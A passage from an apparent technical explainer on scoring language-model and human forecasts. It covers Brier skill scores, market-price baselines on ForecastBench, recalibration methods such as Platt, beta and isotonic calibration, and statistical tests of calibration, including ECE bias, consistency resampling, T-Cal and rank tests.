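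The other four models had skill scores between −0.41 and −0.80, which Nel presents as worse than uninformed guessing. At least part of this seems to come from a scoring error. The prompt asked for a yes or no answer and then for the probability of "yes". GPT-5.2 gave a figure above 50% on 299 of the 300 questions, yet its accuracy and F1 imply that it answered "yes" to only about 70. It apparently reported its confidence in whichever answer it gave, so the scoring treated a confident "no" as a confident "yes". Rescoring from the published error rates at each confidence level gives a Brier score of about 0.25 instead of 0.433, close to the constant forecast's. DeepSeek-V3.2 shows similar signs. A skill score far below zero is a good reason to check what the reported probabilities refer to before judging the forecaster.

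For predictions about a language model's answers, each question can be its own group, with its pass rate as the baseline. Suppose half the questions have a pass rate of 90% and the other half 10%. A constant prediction of 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25, while predicting each question's pass rate scores 0.09. A detector that only separates hard questions from easy ones could also score 0.09, which is a skill of 0.64 against the constant but 0 against the pass rates. The evaluator should estimate each pass rate p from samples other than those being scored. With m such samples, the estimated pass rate has an average Brier score of p(1−p)(1 + 1/m). If the estimate comes from the same m samples being scored, the average is p(1−p)(1 − 1/m), which is better than the p(1−p) expected from the true rate.

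### A market price as the reference

Market prices contain far more information than a base rate, so they are a demanding baseline, and a model's score is misleading if its prompt includes them. ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares language models with superforecasters (people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments), gives some models the market's probability. In *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025), Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported that GPT-4.5 was the best model, with a difficulty-adjusted score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). Relative to always forecasting 0.5, GPT-4.5 achieved 60% of the possible improvement and superforecasters achieved 68%. But on market questions, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts, and 26 of 122 were exact copies.

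*AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports the missing market-price baseline for an earlier set of market questions from the same benchmark. The best language model saw the market price and had a Brier score of 0.109, but would have scored 0.096 by returning that price unchanged. The AIA Forecaster system, also given the price, scored 0.075, a skill of 0.22 against the market.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post, applied the same idea to 527 ForecastBench entries and found 442 significantly worse than the market, and none significantly better after correction for the number of tests. The benchmark scores entries against the market price on the day forecasts were due, but the prompts contained a price ten days older, so the post is not quite accurate in saying that entries lost to the price they were shown. On 3,175 questions, the newer price scored 0.0767 and the older one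 0.0843, so an entry that exactly copied the price in its prompt would lose to the newer price on average. Compared with the older price, 204 of 273 leaderboard entries were level or worse.

Evaluators who want to measure a model's own forecasting ability can withhold the market price. *Do Your Own Research* does this, on the grounds that models with access to the price converge on the crowd's forecast without reliably beating it.

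Leads over a good market are small, and *Foresight Arena* estimates them at between 0.01 and 0.03. If the paired differences vary as much as they did between the two Opus models, detecting a lead of 0.02 with 80% probability takes about 490 questions, and detecting a lead of 0.01 takes nearly 2,000. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of claims that language models match superforecasters, mentions a test against market prices on 64 questions, which is too few to show which was more accurate. With the same variability, the standard error would be about 0.02.

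Human forecasters are another possible baseline. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a p-value of 0.41 for the difference between the top system, from Cassi AI, and the superforecasters. That doesn't establish equality, and the institute notes that its intervals are wide. A paired test wasn't possible because the human forecasts date from 2024 and newer models answered different questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to using these old forecasts as a fixed baseline, though Good Judgment sells superforecasting services.

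The Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament, avoids the problem because people and AI systems answer the same questions. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the round that ended in September 2026. These systems search for news and combine several models, which may explain much of the difference from the question-only results.

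### Recalibrating on held-out data

A poor Brier score can come from scores that carry little information or from informative scores on the wrong scale. The evaluator can separate the two by learning a correction on one part of the data and applying it to the rest. For B, the correction replaces each score (0.8 or 0.05) with the share of positives observed among the items that received it. With 500 items to learn from, B's expected Brier score on new items falls from 0.100 to about 0.068, almost the same as A's, because B's deficit was entirely a scaling error. If a system still does no better than the constant after a well-fitted correction, its scores probably contain too little information about the outcomes.

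Silva Filho and colleagues explain that three common corrections make different assumptions. Logistic calibration, also called Platt scaling, fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters. It suits underconfident systems, whose probabilities are too close to the middle, but it can make overconfident ones worse. It can also distort probabilities that were already calibrated, because the curve can't leave them unchanged. Beta calibration adds a third parameter and avoids both problems. Isotonic calibration fits a non-decreasing step function, which is more flexible but needs more data. It can also create ties, which may change the AUROC.

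Small calibration sets are especially risky with log loss. With 50 items, about 40 would have B's low forecast, and there is a 36% chance that none of them is positive. The corrected forecast would then be 0, and a single positive among the new items with that forecast would make the log loss infinite. Adding one imaginary positive and one imaginary negative to each forecast group before computing its share of positives prevents this.

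A fair comparison also applies the same recalibration to the baseline. *AI forecasting in 2026* claims that a language model beat a human crowd, but the model did so only after Platt scaling, and the crowd's forecasts weren't scaled. A crowd's average forecast can be miscalibrated too, so the comparison doesn't show whether the model or the crowd had more information about the events.

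## Telling miscalibration from sampling noise

The null hypothesis of a permutation test is that the scores carry no information, so a developer hopes to reject it. In a calibration test, the null hypothesis is that the model is perfectly calibrated, so a small p-value is evidence of miscalibration.

Many evaluators skip the test and report only the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between mean score and observed frequency over bins of the score. A low ECE isn't a sign of skill. If 10% of all items are positive, a forecaster who always answers 0.1 averages an ECE of only 0.008 on samples of 1,000 items. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues, 2019) proves more generally that forecasts are calibrated if the items are divided into groups in any way and each item's forecast is its group's true share of positives. The constant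 forecast is the case with a single group. Evaluators therefore need to report a Brier score or log loss alongside the ECE.

### The ECE of a perfectly calibrated model

Suppose a model gives 100 items a score of 0.5, and each item has a probability of exactly 0.5 of being positive. The number of positives follows a binomial distribution, so the observed frequency has a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5/100), or 0.05. A normal variable is on average √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations from its mean, so the observed frequency differs from 0.5 by about 0.04 on average. ECE averages the absolute differences across bins, so positive and negative differences don't cancel. With ten such bins, all with true rates near 0.5, a perfectly calibrated model has an average ECE of about 0.04.

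For n items spread evenly over K bins with true rates near p, the average is roughly 0.8 × √(p(1−p)K/n).

| Items | Bins | Average ECE, rates near 0.5 | Average ECE, rates near 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.013 | 0.008 |

Some evaluators square the gaps instead of taking absolute values, but this doesn't remove the problem. Chatterjee and Barber calculate in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) that the squared version averages about K/(6n) for a calibrated model whose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

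### Consistency resampling

An evaluator can use consistency resampling, a method from weather forecasting, to simulate the results a perfectly calibrated model with the same scores would get.

1. Compute the ECE with the true labels.
2. Keep every item's score and draw a new label for it, positive with a probability equal to the score.
3. Compute the ECE again from the new labels, with the same bins and the same code.
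4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 S times and count the simulated ECEs that equal or exceed the observed one. Call this number b.
5. Report p = (b+1)/(S+1), along with the average simulated ECE.

For the detector that scored six statements, we can list every outcome instead of simulating. Its scores were 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and its ECE was 0.15 with one cut at 0.5. If those scores were perfectly calibrated, the ECE would average 0.20, which is higher than the observed 0.15, and it would be 0.15 or more 82% of the time. The ECE would have to reach 0.45 to give a p-value below 0.05.

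Consistency resampling and the permutation test both keep the scores and change the labels. A permutation test shuffles the labels, which breaks their link to the scores but keeps the number of positives. Consistency resampling draws each label using its score as the probability of a positive, so the scores are calibrated by construction and the number of positives varies between simulations. The table shows the results of both on the earlier test set of 1,000 items with 100 positives, using 9,999 repetitions. Forecaster A gave one group a probability of 0.4 and the other 0.025, matching the share of positives in each. Forecaster B doubled A's probabilities.

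| Forecaster | Permutation test of AUROC | Consistency resampling of ECE |
|---|---|---|
| A | p = 0.0001 | p = 1 |
| B | p = 0.0001 | p = 0.0001 |
| Always 0.1 | p = 1 | p = 1 |
| Always 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 0.0001 |

Only A has the result a developer wants in both columns, a small p-value in the first and a large one in the second.

Vaicenavicius and colleagues use a slightly different version, which resamples the scores with replacement before drawing the labels. Widmann, Lindsten and Zachariah (2019), in *Calibration tests in multi-class classification*, found that this version can reject calibrated models more often than the chosen significance level allows. They simulated 10,000 data sets from a perfectly calibrated model, each with 250 items and ten classes, and tested whether all the class probabilities were calibrated together, not just the highest one. The p-values became less reliable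 as the number of classes grew.

Resampling the scores probably causes at least part of this. A sample of 250 drawn with replacement contains only about 158 different items. Copies of an item fall in the same bin, so the occupied bins hold more items on average, and the simulated ECEs come out too low. Keeping the original scores, as in the steps above, avoids the problem. If the model is calibrated and the items are independent, the real labels then come from the same distribution as the simulated ones.

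Like a permutation test, this test can mislead if it treats related outcomes as independent. Suppose 1,000 forecasts near 0.5 cover 100 elections, with ten questions on each that always have the same answer. A bin of 100 forecasts then contains only ten independent outcomes, and a calibrated forecaster has an average ECE of about 0.12. Labels simulated independently for each question would give an average of 0.04, so the test would wrongly reject the forecaster as miscalibrated. Drawing one label per election solves this if the ten questions have the same forecast. When answers are only partly correlated, the forecasts don't determine their joint distribution, and the simplest remedy is to test one question per election.

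### Tests that don't rely on one set of bins

ECE can also be too low, because opposite errors within a bin cancel. Suppose half the items in a bin have a score of 0.42 and a true rate of 0.52, and the other half have a score of 0.58 and a true rate of 0.48. Every score is wrong by 0.10, but the mean score and the overall rate are both 0.50. The bin therefore adds nothing to the ECE in a large sample. Vaicenavicius and colleagues prove that with fixed bins and unlimited data, the measured ECE can't exceed the true calibration error and is often below it.

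Several newer tests start from the residual, which is the label (1 or 0) minus the score. If the model is calibrated, the product of two different items' residuals averages zero. If scores near 0.8 are all too high, their residuals are negative on average, so the products of pairs are positive on average. The tests differ mainly in which pairs they use.

| Test | Pairs of items | How it gets a p-value or threshold |
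|---|---|---|
| Kernel test | All pairs, weighted by how similar their scores are | A loose bound, or a large-sample approximation |
| T-Cal | Pairs in the same bin, for several numbers of bins | Theory, or consistency resampling |
| Rank test | Neighbours in the list sorted by score | A conservative bound, or a large-sample approximation |

Widmann and colleagues developed the kernel test. A kernel is a function that measures similarity. Here it gives each pair of examples a weight that falls as their scores move apart, at a rate the evaluator has to choose. For yes-or-no outcomes, the test statistic is proportional to the average of (y₁ − s₁)(y₂ − s₂) × k(s₁, s₂) over all pairs, where y is the label, s the score and k the kernel. The statistic averages zero for a calibrated model, so it doesn't have the upward bias of ECE. In the ten-class simulation, the large-sample versions of the test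 rejected the calibrated model about as often as they should and were good at detecting two miscalibrated ones, but the versions with guaranteed bounds detected little of the miscalibration.

In a later paper, *Calibration Tests Beyond Classification*, Widmann, Zachariah and Lindsten (2021) give a more intuitive account. They pair each prediction with its real outcome and with an outcome drawn from the prediction, then compare the two kinds of pair. These have the same distribution exactly when the model is calibrated. The outcome can be a number or something more complex, so the test also works for models that forecast quantities.

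*T-Cal* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2023) keeps the bins but removes the bias. The squared gap in a bin includes the square of each residual, which is positive even for a calibrated model. T-Cal subtracts these squares, leaving only products of residuals from different items. It repeats the calculation with 2, 4, 8 and more bins, and rejects calibration if any result is too high. To keep the overall rate of false rejections at 5%, it divides the 5% among the different numbers of bins.

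The paper's description of its experiments doesn't mention this division, and gives the threshold for each number of bins as the top 5% of simulated values. If Lee and colleagues used those thresholds without the division, calibrated models would fail the test more than 5% of the time, and some of the published rejections may be wrong. An evaluator can avoid the issue by computing a p-value for every number of bins, taking the smallest, and comparing it with the smallest p-value from each simulated data set.

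The newest of these tests, which Chatterjee and Barber published in September 2026, needs no bins or kernel. It sorts the items by score and computes

rankECE = (1/n) × Σ (yᵢ − sᵢ)(yᵢ₊₁ − sᵢ₊₁),

where the sum runs over neighbouring items. Neighbours have nearly the same score, so this estimates the average squared calibration error. On average it never exceeds the true value. The large-sample test rejects calibration at the 5% level if √n × rankECE, divided by the square root of the mean of s²(1−s)², is above 1.645. The finite-sample test is valid for any n of at least four and rejects if

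rankECE > 2√(v ln(2/α)/n) + 2 ln(2/α)/(3n),

where α is the significance level and v is the sum of sᵢ(1−sᵢ)sᵢ₊₁(1−sᵢ₊₁) over neighbouring items, divided by n. For 1,000 scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, the thresholds are 0.0095 and 0.025, so the guarantee makes the test much less sensitive.

The rank test is good at finding errors that change direction often. In one of Chatterjee and Barber's examples, scores run from 0.2 to 0.8, and the true rate alternates between 0.2 above and 0.2 below the score over 25 cycles. If the evaluator uses ten equal-width bins from 0 to 1, the errors nearly cancel, leaving a gap of less than 0.01 in each occupied bin. With 1,000 items, rankECE would average about 0.036, three times the large-sample threshold for these scores.

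The rank test is weaker against a constant error because it uses only neighbouring pairs. If 1,000 evenly spread scores are all too high by the same amount, the large-sample rank test detects the error half the time when it is about 0.10, while consistency resampling of a ten-bin ECE does so when it is about 0.04. In practice, overconfidence that varies smoothly with the score seems more likely than 25 reversals, so the rank test works better as an addition to a binned test than as a replacement.

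Chatterjee and Barber report that the large-sample rank test detects miscalibration about as well as the all-pairs kernel test and runs orders of magnitude faster. In the main simulation supporting this, the miscalibration is easy to detect because an item with score s is positive with probability s − s⁴, so items scored near 1 are almost never positive. The simulation doesn't show which test is better at finding small errors.

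The rank formula assumes that no two scores are equal, although an appendix extends it to ties. Language models that state probabilities in their text output often use only a few round numbers, so many of their scores are tied. For such scores, the evaluator can compare the number of positives at each value with the binomial distribution, as Lee and colleagues do for recalibration methods with a limited set of outputs. Testing many values this way requires a correction for multiple comparisons.

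### Comparing two models

Vaicenavicius and colleagues argue that ECE's upward bias depends on how a model's scores are distributed, so subtracting one model's ECE from another's doesn't remove it. A lower ECE therefore doesn't establish better calibration, though developers often claim it does. In their example, the inputs completely determine the outcome, and half the outcomes are positive. One model outputs 0 or 1 and is always right, while another always outputs 0.5. Both are calibrated, but with a single test item the first model's ECE is 0 and the second's is 0.5.

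The bias can also reverse a comparison on larger samples. Suppose two models each score 1,000 items, and the evaluator uses ten equal-width bins.

| | Evenly spread model | Confident model |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | Half 0.01, half 0.99 |
| True rates | Equal to the scores | 0.03 and 0.97 |
| True calibration error | 0 | 0.02 |
| Average measured ECE | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Average ECE if calibrated | 0.031 | 0.0035 |
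| Expected Brier score | 0.17 | 0.03 |

Only the confident model is miscalibrated, even though its measured ECE is lower. Consistency resampling rejects the hypothesis of calibration almost every time for the confident model and only 5% of the time for the evenly spread model.

Published results also show that a classifier with a lower ECE can fail a calibration test while one with a higher ECE passes. Lee and colleagues recalibrated image classifiers on 2,000 images and tested them on 8,000 others. After isotonic regression, T-Cal rejected the hypothesis that ResNet 50 was calibrated, with an ECE of 0.62%, but did not reject it for VGG-19, with an ECE of 1.13%. They also highlight two recalibrated versions of ResNet 56, of which the one with an ECE of 1.57% failed and the one with 1.84% passed. That pair is weaker evidence, because they used a binomial test on one version and T-Cal on the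 other.

Vaicenavicius and colleagues prefer comparing p-values, but a p-value doesn't measure how large a miscalibration is. On a large enough test set, even a negligible one gets a tiny p-value. A p-value also doesn't show which model gives better probabilities. In the table, the model that fails the test has by far the better Brier score. Similarly, when Vaicenavicius and colleagues trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits, the versions with the lowest log loss quite consistently failed the calibration test.

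Evaluators comparing models should therefore report each model's ECE next to the average ECE from that model's simulations, with the p-value and the numbers of items and bins. A bias-corrected squared calibration error, such as T-Cal's, measures the size of the miscalibration more fairly. A claim that one model's probabilities are better than another's should rest on a paired difference in Brier score or log loss.

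An ordinary bootstrap interval around the raw ECE is not a substitute, because resampling the test items adds more noise to what is already in the data. For the calibrated model with ten bins of 100 items and rates near 0.5, the resampled ECEs average about 0.056, further from the true value of 0 than the original 0.04.

### When the test doesn't reject

Passing a calibration test on a small sample is weak evidence of calibration. Suppose a forecaster's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and are all about 0.10 too high. Consistency resampling of the ECE misses this miscalibration about 60% of the time with 100 items in ten bins, but almost never with 1,000 items.

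A test for one simple kind of error needs less data than a general test. Lee and colleagues describe an older test of this kind, which models the log odds of a positive as a linear function of the score's log odds and checks whether the intercept is 0 and the slope is 1. It suits scores that are generally too high, too low or too extreme, but it can miss errors that alternate between too high and too low across the score range.

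Lee and colleagues prove that if the true rate can be any continuous function of the score, no test can reliably detect a calibration error of 0.1, however many items it uses, because the error might alternate between positive and negative too quickly to detect. Guaranteeing detection requires assuming that the true rate varies somewhat smoothly with the score. Under one common smoothness assumption, detecting an error half as large takes about six times as many items for yes-or-no outcomes, and about 90 times as many for the full set of probabilities over ten classes.

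Lee and colleagues also write that failing to reject the hypothesis of perfect calibration doesn't mean accepting it, although their tables use the word "accept" for models that pass. They suggest that one may treat such a model as calibrated until contrary evidence appears. This is reasonable when mistakes do little harm, but a developer who wants to claim good calibration has to show that the error is small.

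A developer can set a tolerance in advance for the gap between the mean score and the true rate in a bin, such as 0.05, and check whether the data rule out larger gaps. In a bin of 100 items with a rate near 0.5, the 95% interval for the true rate extends about 0.10 in each direction. Even if the mean score equals the observed frequency, the true gap could be about 0.10, twice the tolerance. Narrowing the interval to 0.05 in each direction takes nearly 400 items in the bin.
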